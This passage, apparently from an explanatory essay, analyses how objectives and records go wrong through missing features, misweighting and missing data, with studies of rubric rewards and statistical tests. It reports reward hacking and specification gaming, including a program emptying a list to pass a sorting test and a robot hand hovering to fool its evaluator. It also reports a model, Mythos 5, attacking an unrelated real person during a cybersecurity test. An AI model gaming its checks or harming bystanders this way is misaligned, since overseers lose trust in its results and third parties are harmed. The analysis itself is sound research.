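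Suppose the home-care agency tested its planning program in summer. No plan involved icy roads, so the entry for ice in $F$ is zero, and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. The tests therefore provide no evidence about the true weight for ice, and the program should keep its initial probabilities. If it initially assigned equal probability to weights of 0 and −20 points per icy mile, its expected weight is −10, and it would drive up to ten extra miles to avoid one icy mile, whereas the original program would take the icy road to save any distance.

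Familiar carers are a different case, because the tests did include plans that sent strangers. If the agency looked at those plans and kept the reward, that is some evidence that it did not mind. The strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone at the agency would have noticed that the plans sent strangers.

The method can represent uncertainty only about the weights of features on its list, so a program with no measure of ice cannot represent uncertainty about how much ice matters. Uncertainty can also lead to inaction, since a system has little reason to do anything if almost anything might matter. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want such a system to begin useful plans but stop and ask before a step that would rule out other goals.

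### What a rubric leaves out

These studies used small, simulated problems, but developers now train language models on objectives with the same structure. For tasks with no single right answer, such as medical advice, they write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging a response. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria the response meets. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the usual reward as

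$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. A quality that no criterion mentions has a weight of zero.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a strong judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions. Three other leading models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

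The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that require a response to be correct, or to avoid something, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

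A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should include, but can hardly list every falsehood it should avoid. This makes omission a plausible explanation, though Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They have not yet run the obvious test, which is to add penalties for errors and retrain the model. The judging also matters. Across their training runs, replacing a weak judge with a strong one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The rubric's gaps can explain only some of the remaining loss.

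A criterion can also be on the list and still be outweighed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose "tells the patient to call an ambulance" has a weight of 3 and seven easy criteria have a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets all seven but omits the ambulance scores 0.7, while an answer that mentions the ambulance and meets two easy criteria scores 0.5. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets all the criteria in the group.

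*MetaRubric* (2026) describes the opposite error. The objective includes the feature, but the judge gives a high score for empty assurances or generic safety advice as if they supplied the required content.

### Removing criteria on purpose

The most direct test is to delete part of a reward and train again. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this with a reward for AI agents that use tools such as web search or file systems. The reward had four parts, covering which tools the agent uses, the inputs ("arguments") it gives them, its final response, and its helpfulness. Setting a part's weight to zero removes it from the reward.

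| Part removed | Safety score | Score for using tools correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Response safety | 72.1 | Almost unchanged |
| Tool-use safety | 78.4 | Almost unchanged |
| Argument safety | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4 |

In three of the four results, removing a part weakened whatever it had protected, as expected. But removing argument safety raised the safety score by 6.2 points. Loye and colleagues suggest that the model only appeared safer, because with less guidance on giving tools the right inputs it completed fewer tasks, which left it fewer chances to do harm.

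None of the omissions drove safety to its minimum. The model's safety score was 47.3 before training, and it rose by 25 points even when the reward left out the part for response safety. The remaining parts of the reward probably protected much of what the missing part covered, just as keeping drives short can help keep carers familiar. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such overlap, and it lets optimisation run to its limit, whereas this training ended after three passes through the data.

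Yang and colleagues found that leaving criteria out can even help, if a new random selection is dropped at each training step. They trained models on fixed rubrics with a weaker judge and used a stronger judge to check the answers on other sets of questions. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and later averaged 28.2%, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. Randomly dropping about half of the criteria at each step raised the stronger judge's later average to 30.1%. In science, it raised that average from 50.4% to 57.4%.

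Omitting criteria at random differs from leaving one out permanently, just as losing questionnaires by chance differs from pupils withholding answers out of embarrassment. If each criterion has the same chance $f$ of being absent, its average influence on training, before rescaling, is $1-f$ times what it was, so the criteria keep their relative importance. A model that relies on one trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, gains nothing from it whenever the criterion it exploits is absent. At a drop rate of 60%, the benefit disappeared and the score was half a point lower than with no dropping. Yang and colleagues had expected this to happen once too few criteria remained to cover every aspect of a good answer.

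Randomly dropping criteria from a rubric cannot add a criterion that was never written. If a medical rubric has no penalty for false claims, no random selection of its criteria will include one. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair defects in the rubric before training begins.

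## How much objective misspecification missing features explain

A rubric with no penalty for false claims and a visit planner with no term for familiar carers both go wrong because something is missing. It is tempting to go further and say that every misspecified objective goes wrong in this way. The argument for this strong thesis has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can act only on what it represents.
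2. It treats whatever it does not represent as zero or false.
3. So a misspecified objective is, at bottom, a missing representation.

The weak thesis is that missing features are one of several causes of misspecified objectives. A developer who has listed every relevant feature can stop looking for faults in the objective if the strong thesis is true, but still has to check the weights, the software and much else if only the weak thesis is true.

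### From the premises to the conclusion

The first premise is nearly right. A decision can depend on a fact only if the system receives that fact or something that varies with it. Such proxies are common. In the Boston hospitals, the hour of a blood test partly indicated how worried the doctor was, although no field recorded this.

The second premise fits closed-world rules and hand-written rewards, but not every system. For example, when Tien and colleagues trained a reward model without food as a feature, the model shifted food's value to other features instead of setting it to zero.

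Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The premises show that a missing feature can cause a misspecified objective, but they don't rule out other causes. If a designer types 1 point per visit instead of 10, the visit planner has every feature it needs and will still make bad plans.

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a published defence of the strong thesis. It attributes many failures in robot learning to a mismatch between what the robot represents and what people care about. In one example, a robot earns reward for the dust it collects. Its best strategy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again, because the reward does not measure whether the robot covers the whole house or puts dust on the floor.

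They score the match between the two representations as

$$\psi = -\min_F \sum_s \lVert F^\top \phi_R - \phi_H \rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

Here $\phi_H$ lists the features a person attends to in situation $s$, $\phi_R$ lists the robot's features, and $F$ converts the robot's list into the person's as accurately as possible. The sum is zero if the conversion is perfect, and it grows when the robot lacks something the person cares about. The last term subtracts $\lambda$ for each feature on the robot's list.

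Suppose the person cares about dust collected and dust dumped. If the robot has both features, the score is $-2\lambda$. Adding the colour of the walls as a third feature lowers the score to $-3\lambda$. Bobu and colleagues count superfluous features as a mismatch too, because an irrelevant feature can mislead a learning system. The strong thesis does not count them. Bobu and colleagues also require only that the features can express the right objective, so somebody still has to find the right weights.

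### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, Covid policy, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each faulty reward and then scored the results with the true one. They sorted the faults into three classes:

- Misweighting: the reward has the right features but gives them the wrong relative importance.
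- Ontological: the reward uses a different feature to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- Scope: the reward measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time, such as traffic on highways but not on local streets.

| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Class | Did the true reward fall? | Would an added feature repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
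| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | No |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Partly: commuting time |
| Traffic | Covers speed only near a junction | Scope | Yes | Partly: traffic elsewhere |
| Covid | Health costs count too little | Misweighting | No | No |
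| Covid | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes: political cost |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting replaces the game score | Ontological | No | Partly: the game score |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces total cost | Ontological | Yes | Largely: the price of insulin |

The last column is a judgement based on the descriptions of the rewards, since Pan and colleagues did not test these repairs. "Partly" means that the repair would leave the unsuitable measure in the reward, and that measure might have to be removed.

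In the speed case, a network controlled a car that was trying to join a highway. Smaller networks merged the car and slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stopped it before it could merge. If nine cars drive at 60 mph and the tenth stands still, the average is 54 mph. If the tenth merges and all ten drive at 50 mph, the average is 50 mph. The reward for average speed is therefore higher when the car stops, even though its passengers never arrive.

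In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment prevented too few visits to cover the cost of its insulin. The reward's missing feature is the price if the patient has to pay, but the reward might have had no fault if the patient had full insurance.

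The nine examples comprise four misweightings, four ontological errors and one scope error. An added feature would help, at least partly, with the ontological and scope errors. Four of those five errors lowered the true reward, compared with one of the four misweightings. One possible reason is that a weight that is too small still penalises a large loss, while a weight of zero, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, never does. But nine examples that researchers built for the purpose cannot establish how often either kind of fault does harm. The "no" for smooth movement in Riverraid depends on the comparison, because training for longer on that reward eventually lowered the true reward.

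### Twenty-one cases from a public list

Cases collected from other researchers' work give a different picture. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but not its purpose. *Specification Gaming Examples* is a public list of such cases, and anyone can submit more through an online form. A stored copy has 62 entries, and taking every third one, starting with the first, gives a sample of 21.

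A case counts as a missing feature if adding a measurement to the objective would make the intended behaviour score best, with the software and other terms unchanged. The measurement has to describe the goal rather than the exploit, because otherwise "does not exploit this bug" would be a feature and every case would count. Doubtful cases count in favour of the strong thesis.

| Cause | Cases | Entries |
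|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 6 | Boat race, list sorting, cannibal creatures, disconnected logic gate, circuit that became a radio, robot hand |
| Fault or loophole in a simulator, game or other software | 11 | Aircraft landing, Eurisko's fleet, creatures that push through the floor, self-suffocating creatures, spinning cheetah, model-based planner, pinball, Q*bert, merged weapons, tic-tac-toe, wall sensor |
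| Learned reward that scores a failure as a success | 2 | Block pushing, Pong |
| Bonus for a step towards the goal | 1 | Football robot |
| Test data in a predictable order | 1 | Mushroom classifier |

Only the boat race and list sorting are clear cases of a missing feature. A program meant to repair a sorting routine made it output an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list is in order. Checking that the output contained the original items would have fixed this. The robot hand is a more doubtful case. Instead of grasping an object, it hovered between the object and the camera, so the person judging it thought it had succeeded. Measuring the distance between the hand and the object would have revealed the failure, but so would a better camera angle.

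An algorithm for landing aircraft earned a perfect score by creating forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero. That zero resembles the false zeros in administrative records, but it came from an overflow error rather than a missing feature. The objective already had a field for force, and a second field with the same error would also have held zero.

On this count, missing features explain between two and six of the 21 cases. The list can't show how common each cause is elsewhere, because most of its cases come from games and simulations, and people submit the ones they find striking. Someone else might classify a few cases differently. For example, the tic-tac-toe program won by making moves so far away on the board that its opponents ran out of memory, and a penalty for invalid moves might have fixed this. But the strong thesis would still fail if several cases were reclassified,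 because it has to explain all 21.

### Faults that a complete list of features leaves in place

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) identifies redundancy, reward hacking and preference misalignment as three recurring failures in reward design. All three can occur even when every relevant feature is present.

An objective can include the right features and still combine them in the wrong way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training AI models, describes a reward that added points for behaviour to points for correct answers. In one run the reward stood at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The guide attributes this to adding the scores, because each part raises the reward independently. If a correct answer and tidy formatting are each worth 0.5, a model that formats every answer well but gets none right scores 0.5. Cutting the formatting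 points to 0.1 would still give wrong answers some reward. Multiplying the two scores would give them none, while using the same two features.

A reward can also include something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slightly confusing a means with an end can cause severe misalignment. Environments are vulnerable when a system can rarely reach high-reward states but can often visit others that are valuable mainly for where they lead. Football is like this because goals are rare and a player can touch the ball all the time. The football robot on the public list had a bonus for touching the ball, and it learned to vibrate against the ball. If a goal were worth 100 points and a touch 0.1, a robot that touched the ball ten times a second would earn the equivalent of a goal every 100 seconds. The simplest repair is to remove the bonus.

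Tien and colleagues provide direct evidence that removing features can help. In one task, a simulated arm had to reach a target, and the reward model had all the information it needed. The model predicted 96.6% of new choices correctly, but an arm trained on its reward folded up and spun, succeeding only 10.0% of the time. An arm trained on the true reward succeeded 82.7% of the time. Performance improved greatly when the researchers removed joint angles, speeds and other features that did not affect the true reward, and it worsened as they left more of these features in.

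Finally, a feature can be on the list while the training data contain little evidence about its weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that people who demonstrate a task may neglect features they find hard to attend to or control. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright but ignore how close it passes to a laptop. The robot can measure the distance to the laptop, but it can't infer from these demonstrations how much that distance matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes asking the person questions to determine such weights, but it assumes that someone has already supplied the candidate features.

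### Misreading what a person chose

Systems that learn from people also need a model of how people choose, and that model can be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper chose between both packets, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

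The usual model gives the probability of choosing option $c$ from a set of options $C$ as

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the person's preferences and $\beta$ for how consistently they follow them. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether the shopper prefers flashy packets or good value. The preferred packet has a reward of 1, the other a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. If the set contains both packets, buying the flashy one has a probability of 73% for someone who likes flashiness and 27% for someone who likes value, so the robot becomes 73% confident that the shopper likes flashiness. If the set contains only the flashy packet, both probabilities are 100% and the odds stay even. The purchase was no evidence at all.

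The robot's features include price, weight and packaging, so its reward lacks no relevant feature. A defender of the strong thesis can fairly reply that the robot's model of the shopper omits whether the shopper saw the other packet. The robot treated "not bought" as "seen and rejected", much as a program treats an unticked box as "checked and absent". The case counts against the claim that a wrong objective must lack a feature, but it supports the broader idea that unrecorded facts cause wrong objectives.

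Such mistakes are often harmless. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating a route to a robot on small grids, and tested five kinds of mismatch between the options the person had and the options the robot assumed they had. The median loss was zero for every kind. By far the largest losses came when only the robot considered the best route and the person also had options the robot didn't consider. In the extreme case, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

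More data would not solve this problem. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that assumes behaviour follows from preferences by a rule $f$, when it really follows by a rule $g$. Given unlimited data, the system settles on a reward $R_H$ that satisfies

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. If $f$ and $g$ differ, $R_H$ can be wrong however long the system watches. It need not be. It follows from their results that a system which only misjudges $\beta$ gets the strength of every preference wrong by the same factor and still ranks the options correctly.

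The designer can also be wrong about the system. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) considers people who write a reward that would produce exactly what they want if the robot's abilities and surroundings were as they imagine. If they are wrong about either, there may be no single reward that meets their expectations in both the imagined and the real setting. For example, if an agency expects every client to get a visit before ten, but a closed bridge makes that impossible, no added feature will produce that schedule.

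### When the fact is available and makes no difference

An institution can hold a fact and still decide without it, as HMRC did when it stopped the payments before doing the payroll check. The fact was missing from the decision, but HMRC lacked trained staff, not a place to store the answer, and a new field would not have supplied them. A new field also would not have corrected the coding error for cerebral palsy in Arkansas.

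A system can also have a fact and act against it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes such a case. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack an unrelated software maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation and gave the model increasing amounts of information that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model became more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not fall. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped most of the attacks, but not all.

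This is strong evidence that supplying a fact does not always repair a decision, but weaker evidence about the model's objective, which nobody can observe directly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training. They also found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its target was simulated. Someone defending the missing-feature explanation might therefore argue that the fact never reached whatever part of the network selects actions. The experiment does not rule this out, but "missing" would then refer to an unknown process inside the network rather than a feature that a designer could add.

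### Can any error count as a missing feature?

The defender's replies point to a more general one, which is that any error at all can be redescribed as a missing feature. Let $r$ be the reward that a designer wrote and $r^*$ the reward the designer wanted. Now define a new feature as the difference between them:

$$f_{\text{new}}(s) = r^*(s) - r(s)$$

Adding $f_{\text{new}}$ to $r$ with a weight of 1 gives $r^*$, so one extra feature can repair any misspecified reward. This makes the strong thesis true but trivial, since no possible error could count against it. It also doesn't help anyone find a fault, because calculating $f_{\text{new}}$ requires already knowing the right reward. Someone could just as well claim that every missing feature is a wrong weight, since an omitted feature has a weight of zero.

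The thesis regains its content if a missing feature has to add information. Provided that the recorded values are accurate, there are three possibilities:

- If $f_{\text{new}}$ is a weighted sum of features already in the reward, only the weights are wrong. When a planner awards 10 points per visit and the agency wanted 8, $f_{\text{new}}$ is −2 times the number of visits.
- If $f_{\text{new}}$ is some other function of those features, their combination is wrong, as when a designer adds correctness and formatting instead of multiplying them.
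- If two situations have the same values on every existing feature but deserve different rewards, no function of those features can separate them, and a feature is missing.

Two visit plans with the same mileage and number of visits can differ in how many clients see their usual carer, so the planner lacks a feature that records this difference. Likewise, if the Arkansas amputee's other answers had all matched those of a person with two healthy feet, no formula based on the answers could have given the two people different hours.

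### Adding the field and running the decision again

This condition suggests a practical test, which is to add the field and see whether the decision comes out right. The rule or objective has to use the new field, since otherwise the field couldn't affect the decision, and the people responsible choose its weight. Every other term, weight and threshold stays the same.

The table applies the test to cases from the public programmes and the experiments. Most of the answers are predictions, because few people have run the test.

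| Case | Field to add | Does adding it repair the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Mother who flew home through Dublin | Arrivals in Ireland | Yes |
| Parents with payroll records | None; HMRC already had them | No |
| Arkansas amputee | Amputation | Yes, if the answer affected the hours |
| Arkansas cerebral palsy error | None; the form already had it | No |
| Care program that predicts costs | Illness | Only if illness replaces cost as the outcome to predict |
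| Covid policy | Political cost | Yes |
| Peanut shopper | Whether the shopper saw the cheaper packet | Yes, in the model of the shopper |
| Arm that folded up and spun | None; removing fields helped | No |
| Mythos 5 | That the target is a real, unrelated person | No |

The strong thesis predicts a "yes" in every row, while the weak thesis allows the mixture. Even where the answer is "yes", the missing field may not have been the only fault. HMRC, for example, could have protected the mother in Newry without any new data by writing to her before it stopped her payments. A "no" can also mislead if the people responsible give the new field too little weight, so it is worth trying several weights before ruling a missing field out.

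The test is easiest to run in a simulation, where researchers know the true reward and can repeat the decision as often as they like. A benefits office would need past cases for which it has since established the right answer. It would also need to know which field to try adding, and it is unlikely to try one for amputation if nobody there has considered amputation.

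## What can be detected from the data and the schema alone

An office that doesn't know which field to add can search its existing records for signs of a gap. Software can do this with little effort and finds nulls and crude placeholders fairly well, but it can rarely tell a false "no" from a true one.

### Checking records against the schema

Schema validation uses a program to compare each record with the schema's rules. A rule can make a field required, restrict it to dates, or limit an age to between 0 and 120. Rules can also combine fields, for instance by requiring either an email address or a telephone number. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues, 2026) compared six such tools based on their documentation and found that all of them could check for nulls.

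In JSON Schema, a common language for writing schemas, a required field must be present, but it can contain empty text unless the designer also sets a minimum length. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) tested a schema for decision records, which should state what someone claimed, which rule settled the matter and how to challenge the result. The test used 164 copies of three invented records, with one defect introduced into each copy.

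| Defect | Copies | Rejections by schema validation | Rejections by all four checks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required field deleted | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| A field emptied | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field deleted that only this type of decision needs | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Two parts of the record made inconsistent | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Validation rejected 51 of the 164 copies, but Brandes warns against treating this as an estimate of how many faults it would catch in real records. The total depends on how many copies of each kind Brandes made, and the schema's rules determine which ones are rejected. A more telling result is that a record passed validation with all 19 of the fields that should explain the decision left empty.

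Brandes wrote three more checks, which caught the other defects. But all four checks passed a record that falsely described a split vote as unanimous, because nothing else in the record revealed the error.

Stricter rules can also produce worse data. Brandes examined 25 real statements from a European Union database, in which online platforms explained decisions to restrict content. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty", which passes any check for empty fields.

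Bhadauria and colleagues point out that examining a table alone usually doesn't reveal a missing row. Detecting one requires knowing how many rows to expect or comparing the table with another source.

### Searching for placeholders

Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues, in *FAHES*, a 2018 paper, checked 100 public tables by hand and found placeholders in more than half of them. Their program searches for placeholders in three ways:

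- It learns the usual format of a column, such as ten digits for a telephone number, and flags values that don't fit. It also flags repeated characters, as in 5555555555.
- It flags numbers far from the rest, such as a blood pressure of zero. A placeholder that occurs hundreds of times can look normal because it has so many identical neighbours, so the program removes the other copies before measuring how isolated the value is.
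- It flags a common, plausible value if the records containing it resemble a random sample of the whole table. If clerks enter 1 January 2001 whenever they don't know a date, the records with that date will be about as varied as all the others.

The researchers marked the placeholders in 32 tables from five sources themselves, then tested the program on those tables. It found 73% to 98% of the placeholders, depending on the source, but only 37% to 52% of the values it flagged were placeholders. Someone therefore has to review its list, which is usually short. The third method alone found only 21% to 69% of the placeholders. These figures count each distinct value once, however many records contain it.

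None of the three methods can detect a "no" that stands for a missing answer. It has the right format and is one of only two permitted values. Comparing the "no" records with a random sample doesn't help either. If 94% of the home-care agency's clients have "no" for diabetes, those clients resemble the whole table because they make up nearly all of it. Even a correct warning that "no" sometimes stands for a gap would not identify which clients' answers are missing. Qahtan and colleagues call it "hard to impossible" to detect placeholders when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself.

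A false "no" is easier to find if another field contradicts it, as when a client without recorded diabetes is prescribed insulin. Language models can look for such contradictions without a separate rule for each one. Plazotta and Klettke (2026), in *Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?*, planted errors such as an age that did not match the date of birth, and asked ten models to find them. The models found a smaller share of the errors as the tables grew and errors became more common. The study did not test whether the models could recognise a blank that should have held a value.

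Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) included missing values among the errors they studied in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*. Three models read each table and listed the rows whose errors could affect the answer to a question. The models found every such row in 44% to 61% of cases when those rows were near the top of the table, and in 59% to 73% when the same rows were near the bottom. An office could reduce this effect of row order by shuffling the rows and asking again.

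Those models were smaller or older than the best now available, which would probably find more errors. But the study counted only errors that a person could verify, so its results don't cover a false "no" that fits everything else in the record. Errors also still have to be repaired after they are found. When the models could run code, their accuracy was 39 to 59 percentage points higher on repaired tables than on tables where the errors were only marked.

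### Little's test

When gaps are visible, an analyst can check whether they look accidental. The statistician Roderick Little published a test in 1988 for whether data are missing completely at random (MCAR). The analyst groups the records by which fields have gaps. If the gaps are pure accident, the groups should have similar averages in the fields they share. The test adds up the differences:

$$d^2 = \sum_j n_j\,(\bar y_j - \hat\mu_j)^\top\, \hat\Sigma_j^{-1}\,(\bar y_j - \hat\mu_j)$$

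Here $n_j$ is the number of records in group $j$, $\bar y_j$ lists the group's averages in the fields it has, and $\hat\mu_j$ lists the estimated averages of those fields across all records. $\hat\Sigma_j$ describes how those fields vary, individually and together, so that ordinary variation does not count as a large difference. Under MCAR and with enough records, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which shows how large a value chance alone is likely to produce.

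In the school that asked pupils about obesity, some pupils answered and some did not. Every pupil's age is known, so the test compares the ages of the two groups. By chance alone, $d^2$ would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

| Why answers are missing | Older pupils among those who answered | Older pupils among those who did not | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the older pupils refuse (MAR) | 50 of 150 | 50 of 50 | 66.7 |
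| Half of the obese pupils refuse (MNAR) | 85 of 180 | 15 of 20 | 5.6 |
| Half of the obese pupils refuse, and obesity is equally common at both ages (MNAR) | 90 of 180 | 10 of 20 | 0 |

The test rejects MCAR in the first two cases, so deleting incomplete records may give the school a wrong answer. It does not show whether the data are missing at random (MAR) or not at random (MNAR). A larger $d^2$ also does not mean a worse problem. When $d^2$ is 66.7, the school can fully correct the error by adjusting for age. When $d^2$ is 0, the test does not reject MCAR, even though the obesity rate among the answers is 11.1% and the true rate is 20%.

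If the school uses a tick-box instead, all the records fall into one group, so there is nothing to compare.

### Two explanations for the same records

No other test on the same records could reliably separate MAR from MNAR. In 2008 Geert Molenberghs and others proved that for every MNAR model there is a MAR model that fits the observed data equally well. The second case in the table above shows how this works. The school has these records:

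| | Younger pupils | Older pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, obese | 5 | 15 |
| Answered, not obese | 90 | 70 |
| Did not answer | 5 | 15 |

Two explanations would produce exactly the same records. All 20 pupils who didn't answer may be obese and embarrassed, which would make the obesity rate 20%. Or 5% of younger pupils and 15% of older ones may have lost the form, regardless of weight, in which case about three of the 20 are obese and the rate is 11.5%.

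Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, quote Little's view that analysts usually cannot tell from the observed data whether values are missing at random (MAR). They also dispute the common belief that recording more about each person makes MAR more credible. Among people of the same age, whether a value is missing can be unrelated to the value itself, but become related to it once the analyst adds another field.

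Data can still rule out a particular missingness graph, the diagram of what causes the gaps. Suppose the only arrow into the missingness indicator in the school's graph comes from age. Boys and girls of the same age should then leave gaps equally often, which the school can check. The same should hold for obese and other pupils of the same age, but the school can't check this because it doesn't know which of the pupils who didn't answer are obese.

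Sometimes the numbers rule out a graph in which only obesity causes the gaps. Take the case in which half of the older pupils refuse. The school has 150 answers, and 60% of the obese pupils who answered are older, compared with 28% of the others. If only obesity affected who answered, the true obesity rate $p$ would have to satisfy

$$0.6\,p + 0.28\,(1-p) = 0.5$$

because half of all pupils are older. The solution is 68.75%, which leaves 62.5 pupils who are not obese. But 125 pupils have already reported that they are not, so the graph must be wrong. A graph that passes such checks may still be wrong, as the two explanations above show. Bertossi and Toumani, who use these graphs to answer database queries, assume that the data agree with the graph and leave checking this to separate research.

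Under-reporting is harder still. With a tick-box, the school sees only that 15% of older pupils have a tick. If nobody ticks the box wrongly, that share is the true rate multiplied by the reporting rate:

$$15\% = 15\% \times 100\% = 30\% \times 50\% = 60\% \times 25\%$$

Even if pupils forget to tick the box purely by accident, the school cannot recover the true rate. Accidental omissions would be the easiest case to handle if the gaps were visible. Akpinar and colleagues could estimate reporting rates only by using past outcomes and assuming that values went missing at random within each group.

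### Comparing sites, groups and dates

An office can also compare how often a field is blank, or filled in as "no", in different places or periods. Suppose two of the agency's branches have 1,000 clients each. One has recorded diabetes for 180 and the other for 60, a difference far too large to be chance. Both may have a true rate of 20%, with the first recording 90% of cases and the second 30%. Or both may record 90% of cases, and the second may have fewer clients with diabetes. The agency can use the comparison to decide which branches to investigate, but not to determine which explanation is correct.

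A change over time can be more informative. If the number of clients recorded as having diabetes falls from 180 to 60 in the month a branch introduces a new form, and its clients are the same people, the form is a much more likely cause than a change in their health, because diabetes rarely resolves that quickly. A fall in blanks doesn't always mean the data has improved either, because staff may have started filling a compulsory field with guesses.

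Bhadauria and colleagues formalise such comparisons by measuring the distance between the distribution in the data and the one the analyst expected, and issuing a warning if it exceeds a threshold. They treat the warning as something to be judged, not as proof of an error. Men are rare in breast cancer data because few men get the disease, whereas contract staff in their invented company have few training certificates on file because several departments did not record them.

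Free tools such as Deequ and Evidently can monitor data in this way, but the comparison by Rehberger and colleagues gives no figures for how many gaps the tools find. False alarms are easier to predict, since an agency that tests 40 branches, each at the 5% level, should expect about two even if nothing is wrong.

Comparing branches misses any gap that is the same in all of them. If every branch records 30% of diabetes cases, no branch stands out. Arkansas used one assessment across the state, so comparing offices would probably not have revealed that the assessment had no place to record an amputation.

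### What the data show without assumptions

An analyst who cannot find out why values are missing can still calculate how much difference they could make. Suppose researchers observe 70% of a population, and 20% of the people they observe have a condition. Those people are 0.7 × 20% = 14% of the population. The other 30% of the population might all be free of the condition or might all have it, so the true rate lies between 14% and 44%. The general formula comes from the economist Charles Manski:

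$$P(y=1 \mid z=1)\,P(z=1) \;\le\; P(y=1) \;\le\; P(y=1 \mid z=1)\,P(z=1) + P(z=0)$$

where $y=1$ means that a person has the condition and $z=1$ means that the researchers observed it. The width of the range always equals the share of people with missing values, however large the sample.

The range of values consistent with the data can be too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

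Assumptions narrow the range, and stronger ones narrow it more but are harder to believe. In the first example, researchers might assume that the rate among unobserved people is within ten percentage points of the 20% they saw. The true rate would then lie between 17% and 23%. Assuming MAR gives exactly 20%. Reporting all three results shows readers how much of the precision comes from the assumptions.

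The formula requires the share of missing values, which is unknown when cases are under-reported. If 14% of all clients have a diabetes record and there are no false records, the true rate could be anything from 14% to 100%. If the agency can establish that it records at least half of all cases, the upper limit falls to 28%.

An office can use bounds to choose a default, although they describe populations and do not show which clients are ill. Minimax regret, a rule that Dominitz and Manski discuss, is to pick the option whose worst possible mistake does the least harm. If the office knows nothing about the people with gaps in their records, they might all be eligible or all ineligible. Under this rule, it should pay them if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment, and refuse otherwise.

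### Whether more capable AI would help

Dominitz and Manski argue that more capable AI of the present kind will not remove this problem. The mathematical part of their argument holds for any reasoner. If two populations would produce identical records, no amount of computing can show from those records which one is real.

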